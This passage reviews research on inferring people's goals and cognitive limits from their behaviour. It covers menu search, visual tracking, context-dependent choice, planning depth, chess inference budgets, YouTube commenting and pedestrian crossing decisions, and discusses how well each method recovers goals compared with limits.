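*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* presents an algorithm, sequential inverse plan search, that infers a person's goal without computing a full policy for each possible goal. It assumes that people plan a little way ahead, carry out that part, and then plan again. The algorithm keeps a set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan, and extends a plan only when the person's actions reach the end of it or depart from it. In one test, a simulated person used keys to open doors in a maze and reach one of three gems. After three quarters of the actions, the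 algorithm ranked the right gem first in 74 per cent of cases, and it took an average of 0.86 seconds per step. A standard method that tried to solve the whole maze for each gem took 154 seconds per step and did no better than guessing, because its calculations had not converged. In a smaller world with 125 states, the standard method could finish its calculations, and at the same stage it was right in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for sequential inverse plan search.

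### What a recovery test can show

All these studies used parameter recovery, in which researchers simulate people with known goals or limits, apply the method to the simulated behaviour, and check whether it recovers the known values. If it does, the behaviour contains enough information to identify the values, and the algorithm is accurate enough to extract it, provided that people work as the model assumes. If the method can't recover a habit of ignoring parked cars from simulated drivers who fit the model perfectly, researchers shouldn't trust its estimates of that habit in real drivers. They can discover this before they recruit anyone, and change the task.

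But recovery tests can't show that people are like the model. Suppose an observer assumes that a woman returns to her coat only when she has forgotten searching it, so the share of searches in which she returns equals her forgetting rate. If the observer simulates 100 searches with a rate of 0.3, the simulated woman returns in about 30 of them, and the method recovers the rate to within about 0.05. Now suppose a real woman returns in 30 searches out of 100 because she knows she tends to search carelessly the first time. The observer will again estimate a forgetting rate of 0.3, with the same apparent precision. An assistant that relied on this estimate would keep reminding her that she had already tried the coat, even though she remembers doing so.

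The observer could check the fitted model by using it to predict new behaviour. This would catch some errors, for example if the woman still goes back after writing down where she looked. However, Wu and colleagues' results show that good predictions aren't enough to confirm a goal. Their estimated animal behaved much like the original even though it had different beliefs and costs. If an experimenter made the button easier to press, the two animals might no longer behave alike.

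A stricter test uses one model to simulate people and another to infer their goals. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* varied how persistently the simulated people planned, how randomly they searched, and how they judged their distance from a goal. Some mismatches did little harm, and in the maze with gems, accuracy rose from 73 to 90 per cent when the simulated people judged distances better than the algorithm assumed. But in a task where they stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words, accuracy fell from 87 to 43 per cent when they judged their progress more crudely than the algorithm assumed. Researchers still choose which mismatches to test, and human planning may differ from the model in ways that nobody thought to simulate.

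The same study included a trial with five people, who each produced 30 sequences of actions. The algorithm ranked the right goal first in 79 per cent of cases in the maze and 73 per cent with the blocks. The participants planned however they liked, so the trial tested the model of planning as well as the algorithm. Five people are too few, however, to show how well the result would hold for others.

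## Laboratory experiments with people

Unlike simulations, laboratory experiments can show whether a theory of cognitive limits describes real people. But researchers can't directly observe what a person wants or how fast she forgets, so they need another measurement to check their estimates against.

In most of the experiments, the researchers set the goal. They told participants to find an item in a menu or follow a moving blob, and inferred only limits such as memory and eyesight. As in a tapping test, this method assumes that participants adopt the goal they are given. These experiments have the best checks, because the researchers compared their results with recorded eye movements and a separate eyesight test. In fewer experiments, researchers inferred what people valued. Those experiments had more participants, but only one compared an inferred preference with separate evidence about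 it, so the laboratory evidence is much stronger for limits than for goals.

### Searching a menu

Bailly and colleagues showed 21 paid participants the name of an item and asked them to click that item in a menu of eight as quickly as possible. Sometimes the item was missing from the menu. The researchers recorded when participants clicked and where they looked. In their 2016 preprint, Kangasrääsiö and colleagues tried to infer from the click times alone how people searched, and kept the eye movements to check their inferences.

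They used a model by Chen and colleagues in which a simulated user has ten possible actions. She can look at any of the eight items, select the item she is looking at, or declare that the target isn't there. The menu has two groups of four related items, and looking at an item shows her how close its meaning is to the target. Her reward is

reward = 10,000 × correct − 10,000 × error − time

where *correct* and *error* are 1 or 0 and time is in milliseconds. Being right instead of wrong is therefore worth 20,000 points, or 20 seconds of searching. Another look that takes 300 milliseconds pays off if it raises her chance of being right by more than 1.5 percentage points, so she rarely guesses. The modellers chose these numbers and did not estimate them from the participants.

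In *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues (2017) report three studies with this model, all using BOLFI. In the first, they inferred only the length of a fixation, the time the eye rests on one item. Chen and colleagues had set it to 400 milliseconds based on someone else's experiment. With that value, the model predicted an average search time of 1.49 seconds, but participants took 0.92 seconds. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues inferred a fixation of 244 milliseconds, and the model then predicted 0.93 seconds.

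One adjustable number can usually match one average, so this is a weak test. When the researchers looked separately at menus without the target, the model predicted searches four to six times as long as the real ones. Its strategy also varied between training runs. Chen and colleagues had found that the simulated user looked at the top item and then jumped to the fifth, where the second group begins. When Kangasrääsiö and colleagues trained the original model three more times, none of the three simulated users reproduced the pattern that this jump had left in the participants' data. They concluded that several strategies are probably almost equally good, and that the learning algorithm can learn any of them. A person can therefore have the same goal and limits as the simulated user and still search differently.

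For the second study, they added three features to the model one at a time. The first was a delay for selecting an item. The second was a chance of recalling the whole menu at the first glance, since participants saw the same menus repeatedly. The third was a chance of taking in the items just above and below the one the user is looking at. They fitted every version to the completion times, which they now separated by whether the menu contained the target.

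| Model | Time, target missing | Time, target present | Fixations, target missing | Fixations, target present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,500 ms | 770 ms | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| With selection delay | 1,300 ms | 1,000 ms | about 6 | about 3 |
| With delay and recall | 570 ms | 980 ms | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| With delay, recall and neighbouring items | 640 ms | 1,000 ms | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Participants | 490 ms | 970 ms | 1.9 | 2.2 |

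The last two versions predict the number of fixations almost exactly, although they were fitted only to click times. This is the best evidence in the paper that click times can reveal something about what goes on before the click. The evidence is only partly independent, because the eye movements had helped the researchers decide what to add to the model. They added recall after noticing that some participants gave up on a missing item after one fixation, and neighbouring items after noticing that the model made too many fixations. The neighbouring items were also close enough to fall within the sharp centre of vision, which was a reason to include them regardless of the fit.

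The estimated limits changed as the researchers expanded the model, even though the participants were the same and only the structural prior had changed. The estimated chance of recalling the menu fell from 87 to 69 per cent when the researchers allowed the modelled user to see neighbouring items. The estimated fixation time went from 210 milliseconds to 170, then 290, then 280.

The fixed reward may have affected these estimates too. A participant who cares little about mistakes will also give up early on a missing item. The model assumes that all users care about mistakes equally, so memory and eyesight are the only possible explanations for early quitting. If the researchers had let the penalty for an error vary, they might have estimated that the same participant was less careful and had a worse memory.

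In the third study, the researchers chose five participants, ranging from typical to unusual, and fitted recall and sight of neighbouring items separately for each. Estimated recall ranged from 54 to 76 per cent, and the estimated chance of seeing a neighbouring item from 87 to 96 per cent. For most of the five, the individual model had smaller errors than the group model on at least three of four measures. The researchers had used two of those measures, both completion times, to fit the individual models, so only the other two, both counts of fixations, were a new test. Both models fitted one participant badly. This person made more fixations when the target was missing (3.1) than when it was present (2.7), and may have been unusually careful, a difference in goal that the model couldn't represent.

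### Four ways to fit the same people

Kangasrääsiö, Jokinen and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation*, reused the menu data to test how much the results depend on the fitting method. They fitted a slightly simpler model to data from ten participants and tested its predictions on nine others. They gave each of four fitting methods about 700 hours of processor time.

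| Method | Fixation | Selection delay | Chance of recalling the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 260 ms | 150 ms | 61% |
| Nelder–Mead (local search) | 220 ms | 290 ms | 51% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 150 ms | 430 ms | 22% |
| Approximate Bayesian computation | 220 ms | 290 ms | 58% |

According to one row, these people usually remember the menu, but according to another they usually don't. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues say that probably none of the methods had fully converged, because a single trial of the model took hours. The limits also compensate for one another. Shorter fixations leave time for more fixations, so a user who looks quickly and remembers little can finish as fast as one who looks slowly and remembers a lot.

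The last two rows show the effect of a parameter prior. Both come from the same kind of search, but only approximate Bayesian computation used existing knowledge about plausible values. Earlier research on eye movements puts the average fixation at about 225 to 400 milliseconds, so the estimate of 150 made without the prior is implausibly short. The prior raised it to 220, and the estimate of recall rose with it from 22 to 58 per cent, which shows that knowledge about eye movements can correct an estimate of memory. Some of the rise, however, came from the prior for recall, which was centred on 69 per cent, a figure the 2017 paper had estimated from the same data. The more plausible limits also predicted the behaviour of the nine other participants slightly less well, so a researcher who chose by accuracy alone would have chosen the wrong fixation time.

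The same paper includes a model, built in the ACT-R architecture, of how people get faster at a new kind of arithmetic problem. The four methods gave closely matching estimates for two of the model's four estimated parameters, including the one that sets how quickly people retrieve a fact. Estimates of a third, the baseline activation of items in memory, ranged from 6.9 to 16.9 because changing it made little difference to the predicted times. Any single value reported for it would therefore have depended on the fitting method used.

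### Following a moving blob

A researcher can measure how precisely someone sees the position of a faint blob by showing it twice in slightly different places and asking which time it was further to one side, but this takes hundreds of tedious trials. Bonnen and colleagues instead had people follow a randomly moving blob with a mouse, which takes a few minutes. They estimated each person's visual noise with a Kalman filter, the best procedure for tracking a position from noisy observations when the noise is normally distributed. The estimates rose and fell with those from the traditional test but were consistently larger.

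Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, argue that the Kalman filter counts other things as poor eyesight. A person's hand is unsteady, and she may not think it worth chasing every small movement of the blob. They include both in the model. In simplified form, the participant chooses movements that minimise

J = Σ [(xₜ − pₜ)² + c uₜ²]

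where xₜ is the position of the blob at time t, pₜ is the position of the cursor, uₜ is the size of the movement and c is how much she minds moving.

Suppose she considers only her next movement and believes she is 12 millimetres behind. She then minimises (12 − u)² + cu², which gives u = 12/(1 + c). If c is 0.5, she moves 8 millimetres. Someone who doesn't mind moving but sees the blob poorly might also move 8 millimetres, because she gives her latest glimpse only two thirds of the weight and her earlier estimate the rest. A single movement can't distinguish the two explanations, but a few minutes of tracking can, because poor eyesight makes the cursor wander at random around the blob, while reluctance to move makes it lag smoothly behind.

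Straub and Rothkopf compared four models, each of which includes the one before as a special case. The first was a Kalman filter, and the others added, in turn, an unsteady hand, the effort of moving, and mistaken beliefs about how the blob moves. For example, a person might expect the blob to keep going in the same direction and overshoot when it doesn't.

The researchers first checked that their method recovered known values, using 200 simulated people. With two minutes of tracking, the 95 per cent interval for visual noise ran on average from 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value. Simulations by other researchers had found an interval of 0.6 to 1.6 times the true value after 800 traditional trials, which take about 20 minutes. When the simulated people were reluctant to move, the models that ignored this reluctance overestimated their visual noise.

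They then reanalysed data from three people who had done both tasks with the same blobs, at six levels of visibility. For each person, the noise estimates from tracking had a correlation above 0.88 with those from the traditional test, but the tracking estimates were still too large. At the five easier levels, the full model's estimates were 2.39 times those from the traditional test, and the Kalman filter's were 3.46 times. At the hardest level, the ratios were 4.40 and 5.87.

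Before June 2024, the paper gave the factors for the five easier levels as 1.20 and 1.73, which made the new method look nearly right. Straub and Rothkopf (2024) explain in *Correction* that their code had multiplied the traditional estimates by √2 instead of dividing by it, so every ratio was half what it should have been. They say the correction leaves their conclusions qualitatively unchanged, and the full model does remain closer to the traditional test than the Kalman filter does. But its estimate is now 139 per cent too high instead of 20 per cent, so it can no longer pass for a measurement of eyesight without further explanation.

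Straub and Rothkopf discuss some explanations for the gap at the hardest level. The visual system may combine visual information over a longer period when the image is faint, or people may give up following a blob they can still see. Giving up is a change of goal, but a model that assumes a constant desire to keep up will attribute it to poor eyesight.

The full model described people's tracking better than the Kalman filter did. The researchers measured how strongly the cursor's movements followed the blob's earlier movements at each delay, and compared this pattern with the one each model produced. The correlation was 0.86 for the full model and 0.61 for the Kalman filter. In a separate experiment, three people followed a target with a finger. The full model best described the tracking of two of them, and the version without mistaken beliefs best described that of the third.

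The experimenters set the main goal, but a person's reluctance to move is partly a preference, like Janice's dislike of climbing. The three participants seemed to differ in this reluctance, but no separate measurement shows whether they really did, since the traditional test measures only eyesight.

Later researchers have taken up the method or proposed others. *Continuous psychophysics for two-variable experiments* (2023) presents a model with fewer equations and parameters that handles tasks in which two things change at once. *Study protocol TransTAM* (2024) describes a plan to use inverse optimal control in research on emotional disorders. It draws partly on earlier findings that people with major depression find physical effort more costly and that anxious people move in a more rigid and repetitive way. If the costs inferred from tracking were higher in people with depression, that would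 be some outside evidence that the costs measure something real. *Computational elements of natural vision* (2025) reviews experiments that use longer sequences of actions with uncertain results, as a step towards modelling everyday behaviour.

### Choices that depend on the other options

Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30 per cent prefer London, and both trips include free coffee. A travel agent adds a third option, London without the coffee. Hardly anyone wants it, yet the share choosing London with coffee rises to 40 per cent. The Boltzmann rule can't produce this result, because under that rule a new option takes the same proportion from each of the others, so the share choosing London with coffee could only fall. Psychologists have found such effects in many kinds of choice, and some have concluded that people have no stable preferences to infer.

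Andrew Howes and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2016, that people have stable preferences but are unsure how good each option is, so they also use comparisons between options as evidence. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024) start from this explanation in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*.

Suppose, for example, that hotel A is cheaper than hotel B, but B has better reviews. A traveller cares equally about cheapness and reviews, each scored from 0 to 1, but she can tell only how the hotels rank on each, not how far apart they are. If every score was equally likely beforehand, the better of two hotels has an expected score of 2/3 and the worse 1/3, so A and B both have an expected total of 1. Then add hotel C, which is more expensive than B and has reviews better than A's but worse than B's. With three hotels, the expected scores for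 first, second and third place are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A is first on price and last on reviews, so its total is still 1. B is second on price and first on reviews, so its total rises to 1.25. Adding C therefore gives the traveller a good reason to choose B, even though her tastes haven't changed.

In the full model, the person also has a rough sense of each option's overall value, and she sometimes gets a comparison wrong. She combines this information by Bayes' rule and picks the option with the highest expected value. To infer her tastes, an observer would have to sum over everything she might have perceived, which takes too long. De Peuter and colleagues therefore trained one neural network to approximate her expected values and another to approximate her choices. On gambles with three options, the first network ranked the options in the same order as the original calculation 92 per cent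 of the time.

The researchers tested the model on four sets of human choices that others had collected. One contained choices between three hotels, and one between six imaginary cars that ran on alternative fuels. In another, people saw pairs of voting districts and said which was more compact. In the last, people ranked three properties by value for money, given the rent and their own earlier estimates of what each was worth. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of choices that the researchers had held back from the fitting, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

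| Model | Hotels | Districts | Cars | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rule | 573 | 3,432 | 7,414 | 103,669 |
| Context effects learned from data | 553 | 3,305 | 7,290 | 100,683 |
| Cognitive model | 536 | 3,371 | 7,322 | 100,450 |
| Cognitive model plus learned effects | 536 | 3,276 | 7,345 | 99,147 |

The cognitive model beat the Boltzmann rule on all four. It did not always beat a more flexible model that learned from data how the other options shift people's choices, and the flexible model did better on districts and cars. De Peuter and colleagues think the cognitive model did poorly on cars because they had too few sets of options to train the network. Its advantage was clearer when data were scarce. For 75 of the people who had judged properties, the researchers gave the models one answer at a time, up to 25. From the first answer onwards, the cognitive model predicted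 the remaining choices better than the Boltzmann rule or the learned model.

For districts, De Peuter and colleagues could check the inferred utility as well as the predictions, because small groups of participants had separately ranked six sets of districts by compactness. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between the inferred utility and the participants' rankings was 0.162 with the Boltzmann rule, 0.286 with the learned model and 0.622 with the cognitive model. Ignoring ties, this means that the utility inferred with the cognitive model put 81 per cent of pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 58 per cent for the Boltzmann rule.

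This is the most direct laboratory evidence here that a theory of cognitive limits helps to recover the utility behind people's choices. It also shows that predictive accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a model infers that utility. The cognitive model predicted choices between districts less than 2 per cent better than the Boltzmann rule, and less well than the learned model. Yet its inferred utility agreed far better with the rankings than the utilities inferred by the other two.

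The evidence is still thin, with only six sets of rankings. De Peuter and colleagues report p < 0.001 from a Wilcoxon test, but six pairs can't give a value below about 0.016, so they presumably counted their 25 repeated fits as separate evidence. They also had to use a parameter prior, based on their own understanding of the model, to get utilities that agreed with the rankings. Some of the advantage may come from that prior rather than from the cognitive theory itself.

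The test also concerned a judgement rather than a wish, since participants only said which district looked more compact. In the property task, too, the experimenters told people what to look for. Only the choices of hotels and cars involved people's own tastes, and the researchers tested predictions of those choices without a separate record of what people liked. The paper's remaining case studies, such as helping an engineer design the front of a car, used simulated users.

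### How far ahead people look

A pedestrian who waits at the kerb may like waiting, or she may want to cross but foresee a collision. What an observer should conclude about her goal therefore depends on how far ahead she plans. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) infer both a reward and a depth of planning that can change from moment to moment.

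They build on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which sets two networks against each other. One produces behaviour, and the other tries to tell that behaviour from the participants' and in doing so learns a reward. The standard version assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. Kim and colleagues train four policies that share one reward but add it up explicitly over different numbers of steps, with a rough estimate for everything after that. They then mix the policies:

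π(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) πʰ(a | s), summed over the planning depths h

Here πʰ is the policy that looks h steps ahead, and p(h | s) is the weight it gets in situation s. Because the weights depend on the situation, the modelled person can look further ahead on an empty road than in front of an approaching car, or the reverse.

The data came from two computer games. In one, 52 people crossed a road within 30 seconds, with points for progress and finishing early and penalties for collisions. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane motorway and scored more the faster they drove. On scenes held back from training, the action the standard method ranked highest matched what the participant did 54.9 per cent of the time for pedestrians and 62.9 per cent for drivers. The new method raised this to 64.7 and 71.8 per cent. It also beat a version with the same policies whose mixture stayed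 fixed within each scene (61.7 and 67.5 per cent), so the gain doesn't come just from having more parameters. A network that copied participants' actions without inferring any reward did better still (68.9 and 79.4 per cent).

The result for goals is less encouraging. Kim and colleagues found that the reward learned by their method correlated with the one learned by the standard method at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Two runs of the same method with different random starting points correlated at about 0.80 to 0.85 for pedestrians and 0.83 to 0.88 for drivers. A better account of foresight therefore changed the inferred reward only a little more than rerunning the same program did, if at all. Kim and colleagues present this as a sign that the rewards are consistent, but both methods could equally be making the same mistake. The similarity gives no reason to think that modelling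 foresight made the reward more accurate.

Both methods, including the standard one, distinguished what participants wanted from what they did. The crossing game was divided into ten kinds of situation, according to the part of the road and the distance to the nearest car. The learned reward favoured stepping forward over standing still in all ten, although participants stood still more often in six of them. This is a sensible interpretation of someone who wants to cross and is waiting for a gap.

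Kim and colleagues could not observe how far ahead participants looked, so they compared the inferred depth with questionnaire answers. People whose inferred depth varied less across situations reported more anxiety, with a correlation of −0.295 (p = 0.033). When the researchers controlled for how well people played, the correlation weakened to −0.225 and was no longer significant (p = 0.108).

### Guessing what a robot prefers

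Zhang and colleagues tested their model against human judgements. They showed ten people pictures of a robot travelling across a grid to a red or a blue charging station, sometimes around walls. Participants knew that the robot preferred one colour but also wanted to save energy, so it might go to the other station if that was closer. After each picture, they rated from 1 to 5 how likely the robot was to prefer each station. There were eight tasks, each with five pictures of a different robot. In five of the tasks, the early pictures suggested that the robot preferred one colour and the later ones suggested the other.

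The model made the same judgements by simulating a robot that incurred a small penalty for each movement and received a different reward at each station, and searching for the rewards that best reproduced the path in the picture. The result from each picture became the prior for the next. Across the 40 pictures, the model's average ratings accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in the participants' average ratings (R² = 0.78), with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's ratings were more cautious than the participants'. Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted the model to fit the participants.

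This experiment tests how people infer preferences. It does not test whether anyone can recover a human goal, because the only agent was a drawn robot whose preferences the researchers chose. People and a model can agree about what someone wants and both be wrong. The result still matters for an assistant that has to explain its guesses, since people will more easily follow an assistant that draws the conclusions they would.

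The sample of ten participants is small, but Zhang and colleagues argue that more would probably not have changed the averages, because the participants agreed closely with one another. A more serious weakness is that they did not compare the model with any alternative. An observer who followed a simple rule, such as trusting a choice only when the robot passes a nearer station to make it, might match people's ratings just as well without simulating a planner.

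### Whether limits carry over between tasks

The same three people saw the same blobs in both tasks, so the tracking data allow a direct test of whether a limit stays the same from one task to another. Blobs that were harder to place in the traditional test were also harder to follow, but the size of the limit did not carry over well.

An error of that size would badly distort an inferred goal. If the walker who likes the scenic route judged distance 2.39 times less precisely on real walks than in a test with plain routes, an observer relying on the test would infer that the scenery was worth 150 metres to her, when it was actually worth about 220.

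Some of the mismatch may come from the traditional tests. Straub and Rothkopf point out that even standard tests of the same sense often disagree, because one might rely on memory, for example, and another on spatial attention. There may be no single measure of a person's vision that researchers could apply across tasks. Estimated limits carry over better between conditions of the same task. The finger-tracking experiment had five conditions, which differed in how erratically the target moved. When Straub and Rothkopf fitted the models to four conditions and predicted the fifth, the full model predicted best and gave the most consistent estimates of visual noise.

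In the menu studies, a fixation duration of 400 milliseconds, taken from published research, made the predicted searches more than 50% longer than the real ones. A parameter prior that allowed a range of values did better because the data could still change the estimate.

Planning depth looks the least likely to carry over from one task to another. In the games that Kim and colleagues studied, more impulsive drivers shifted towards deeper planning when a car was near, with a correlation of 0.42 after allowing for their scores. More impulsive pedestrians tended to shift the other way, but the correlation of −0.25 wasn't statistically significant. Kim and colleagues suggest that impulsive people exaggerate what most players do, which was to plan further ahead near a car in the driving game and less far ahead in the crossing game. That is possible, but the two games had different players, so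 we don't know whether a person's planning depth in one would predict their planning depth in the other. The estimates of how much each driver shifted were also unreliable. They agreed only weakly, at 0.17 to 0.28, when the researchers retrained the model from new random starting points.

None of these experiments measured a limit in one task, held that estimate fixed, and used it to infer an unknown goal in another. A researcher could do this by first testing how accurately each participant compares prices and ratings, then paying them to choose hotels under a private rule. Half might earn more for choosing cheap hotels and half for choosing well-reviewed ones. An analyst who knew the test results but not the payments would infer each person's rule from their choices. The inferred rule could then be checked against the real one, which is not usually possible.

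## Records of behaviour outside the laboratory

A hotel booking site records far more choices than any experimenter could pay for, but nobody knows what each customer wanted. A customer who took the cheapest room may have been short of money or planned to spend the whole visit outdoors. The record also leaves out much of her situation. It may list the hotels on the page but not how far she scrolled or whether a friend had warned her about one of them.

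An analyst can check a model against a record of behaviour outside the laboratory by fitting it to some of the choices and predicting the others, or by comparing an inferred cognitive limit with an outside measure of skill, such as a chess player's rating. Either check can expose a bad model, but neither can confirm that the inferred goal is the real one. Reversing both the correct goal and the correct planner leaves the predicted choices exactly the same, and a rating measures a player's skill rather than her goal.

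### A planner that can stop early

Suppose a woman in a maze walks to an orange star instead of a blue one when routes to both are easy to find. In a second maze the orange star is no further away, but the route to it is harder to work out, and she walks to the blue star. Boltzmann rationality can't explain the change, because the best route to each star is worth as much to her as before. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives an example of this kind and explains the switch by a limit on how far she searches. Someone who knew the limit could help her with a single hint at the start.

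Their method needs a planner that improves its answer step by step and can give its best answer so far whenever it stops. Computer scientists call this an *anytime algorithm*. The number of steps before it stops is the person's *inference budget*, which the analyst can't see. The probability of an action is therefore an average over possible budgets:

P(a | s) = Σ p(b | η) π(a | s, R, b), summed over all budgets b

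R is the goal, π(a | s, R, b) is the probability that a planner with that goal takes action a in situation s after planning for b steps, and η describes how often a particular person or group has each budget. The person draws a new budget for every decision, so she may think hard about one move and hurry the next.

For example, suppose a chess player looks one move ahead on 70 per cent of her turns and three moves ahead on the rest. She sees a tempting capture that would lose her queen two moves later. Suppose also that she would make the capture 80 per cent of the time after looking one move ahead, and 5 per cent of the time after looking three. Under the model, the probability that she makes it is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 58 per cent. If she does make it, the probability that she looked only one move ahead rises from 70 to 97 per cent.

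Jacob and colleagues fit the model by looking for the goal and the budget distributions that together make the recorded actions most probable. They don't need to run the planner separately for each budget, because a search with the largest budget also produces the answer for every smaller one.

These models usually assume that everyone in a population has the same goal and that only their computational budgets differ. When two people act differently in the same situation, the model can then explain the difference only by their budgets or by chance. This strong structural prior is more suitable for chess than for hotel choice.

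### Routes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. The table shows how often each model's top prediction was right. In the first two tasks, the comparison model is a fitted Boltzmann model. In chess, it is a fixed-length search with a different adjustable setting, which controls how closely it keeps to the moves people usually make.

| Task | How the researchers grouped people | Comparison model | Hidden budget |
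|---|---|---|---|
| Next step in a maze | By true budget | 20% | 44% |
| Colour a speaker meant | By the pair's success | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colour a speaker meant | By difficulty of the round | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Next chess move | By player's rating | 43.77% | 44.17% |
| Next chess move | By opponent's rating | 43.84% | 44.17% |
| Next chess move | By time allowed | 43.61% | 44.15% |

The large gain in the maze comes from simulated people, whom the researchers generated with the same planner they then fitted. Each maze had five exits of different value, and the simulated people searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method recovered these limits almost perfectly, while the fitted Boltzmann model barely distinguished them. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining prediction errors came entirely from the inferred values of the exits, which are the goals. That is probably too strong,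 since the simulated people chose partly at random and no model could have predicted every step. But if it is even roughly right, goals were harder to recover than limits, even though the model of the person was correct.

The colour data cover almost 47,000 rounds from 948 games that other researchers had organised online. A speaker and a listener both saw three colours, and the speaker had to describe one of them so that the listener would pick it. A speaker who reasons about the listener might call a purple patch "blue" because another patch is also purple. The listener can then reason about why the speaker chose that word, and so on. The budget is the number of steps of such reasoning.

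The game recorded which colour the speaker had to describe, so an analyst can check an inferred intention against the true one, which few records allow. Taking every description literally gave the right colour 83.3 per cent of the time. With pairs grouped by success, the hidden-budget model raised this to 84.0 per cent, almost the same as the Boltzmann model. With rounds grouped by difficulty, it did worse than taking the words literally. When the researchers instead predicted which colour the listener picked, the hidden-budget model beat the Boltzmann model by 0.8 points in the first grouping and did worse by 0.6 points in the second.

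Going by their inferred budgets, the least successful pairs appeared to speak only literally, while the more successful ones sometimes reasoned about the listener. But the researchers measured success in the same games they used to infer the budgets, so a speaker who chose clear words by chance would have looked both more successful and more thoughtful.

The chess experiment used games from the website Lichess. A network trained on about six million moves predicted what people would play and who was likely to win. A search then examined promising continuations one at a time, and the number of positions it examined was treated as the budget. The network alone predicted 42.06 per cent of moves, and a search with a fixed budget of 100 predicted 43.64 per cent. Fitting a separate budget for each rating group raised this to 44.17 per cent. The advantage over the comparison model was 0.4 percentage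 points, or about 48 of the 12,040 moves in the test set.

Jacob and colleagues assumed that chess players were trying to win, so their study tests only the inference of limits. The inferred budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. The fitting program used ratings to group players, but the model did not require stronger groups to have larger budgets. The link between budget and rating is therefore external evidence that the budget measures something about ability.

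The link between the budget and players' ratings is weaker evidence that the budget measures how far players search. A strong player may recognise a good move at once, from years of practice, and the model can represent this only as a longer search. The comparison model's setting also changed with rating, though less clearly. The link with the time allowed is more specific to search, because a player with less time has to stop sooner. But people choose which kind of game to join, and those who like fast games may also play differently when they have longer.

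Differences in players' goals would also appear as differences in the estimated budget. If some players enter a two-minute game to try out wild attacks and don't much mind losing, the model's estimate of how much they think will be lower. In most everyday records, the analyst has no rules that define winning.

### What YouTube viewers appear to want

Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, inferred goals and attention costs together from about 140,000 videos published between 2007 and 2015. They treated all viewers of a category, such as gaming or news, as a single decision-maker. The situation this decision-maker faced was defined by whether a video had passed 10,000 views after one day. Its six possible actions were defined by whether, after two days, the video had many or few comments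 (divided at 100) and a negative, neutral or positive balance of likes and dislikes.

They applied Caplin and Dean's test of whether a cost of attention could explain people's mistakes. Here, the test's condition on attention requires that the viewers could not have gained overall by swapping the attention they gave to one category with the attention they gave to another.

Hoiles and colleagues compared the 18 categories in pairs, and ten categories, containing 90 per cent of the videos, passed the test. The pairs that passed had an average margin of 0.7 per cent of the size of the utilities, and those that failed missed by about 0.1 per cent. The researchers conclude that commenting was approximately rational in every category. But because the margins were so small, a small change in the data could also have made many of the ten fail.

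Without the condition on attention, all 18 categories passed, and the average squared error of the predictions rose from 2.45 to 3.85. This suggests that the theory of attention helped, since it ruled out some utility functions and the remaining ones predicted better. The comparison is rough because the error treats the six responses as points on a scale, with "few comments, positive" next to "many comments, negative".

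Hoiles and colleagues report that the inferred utilities predict commenting with 83 per cent accuracy. The figure comes from 18 predictions, one each for popular and unpopular videos in nine categories. They checked each prediction against the response most closely associated with that level of popularity in held-out videos. Fifteen predictions were right about whether there would be many comments or few, and five matched the exact response out of six possibilities. Always predicting many comments for popular videos and few for unpopular ones would have been right in 16 of the 18 cases.

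The inferred goal is also hard to interpret. Hoiles and colleagues conclude that users prefer to comment on popular videos. But a video with more viewers will usually get more comments even if nobody cares about popularity. Their own data follow the curve

comments = 0.023 × views^0.88

which gives about 10 comments for 1,000 views and 580 for 100,000. That is 1 comment per 100 views for the less popular video and about 0.6 for the more popular one, so each view of the popular video was less likely to produce a comment. The preference belongs to an imaginary decision-maker made up of thousands of people, and need not belong to any of them.

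### Crossing the road

Pedestrians are more willing to cross in front of a distant, fast car than a close, slow one, even when both would take the same time to reach them. An observer who assumed that pedestrians have perfect eyesight might infer that they like danger, while earlier researchers have described the behaviour as a bias in judging arrival times.

Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, use the limits of vision to explain why people cross more readily in front of faster cars. Their simulated pedestrian judges a car's distance from its angle below the horizon, makes random errors in that angle, and combines successive glimpses as well as the errors allow. After learning by trial and error, it showed the same tendency. Wang and colleagues think this is because, for the same arrival time, the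 simulated pedestrian's estimates vary more when the car is slow, but they say they can't fully explain it.

Twenty people watched cars in virtual reality and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. The full model combined visual noise with a dislike of *looming*, the rapid growth of an approaching object in one's view, and its average crossing times differed from people's by 0.34 seconds. The difference was 0.94 seconds with only the dislike of looming, 1.30 with only visual noise and 2.90 with neither. With neither, the simulated pedestrian had perfect vision and crossed as soon as it was safe.

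The researchers fitted both a limit, visual noise, and a preference, the dislike of looming, which is part of the goal. In the full model, a stronger dislike delayed crossing and more noise slightly hastened it, so changing both could leave the average time the same. The researchers set the rest of the reward by hand: 20 points for a safe crossing, −20 for a collision and a small penalty for time.

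Each person had only 14 trials, too few to show reliable differences between individuals. One pair of values shared by all 20 people fitted almost as well as a separate pair for each. The shared pair did better on a standard score that penalises extra parameters (1,098 against 1,146; lower is better).

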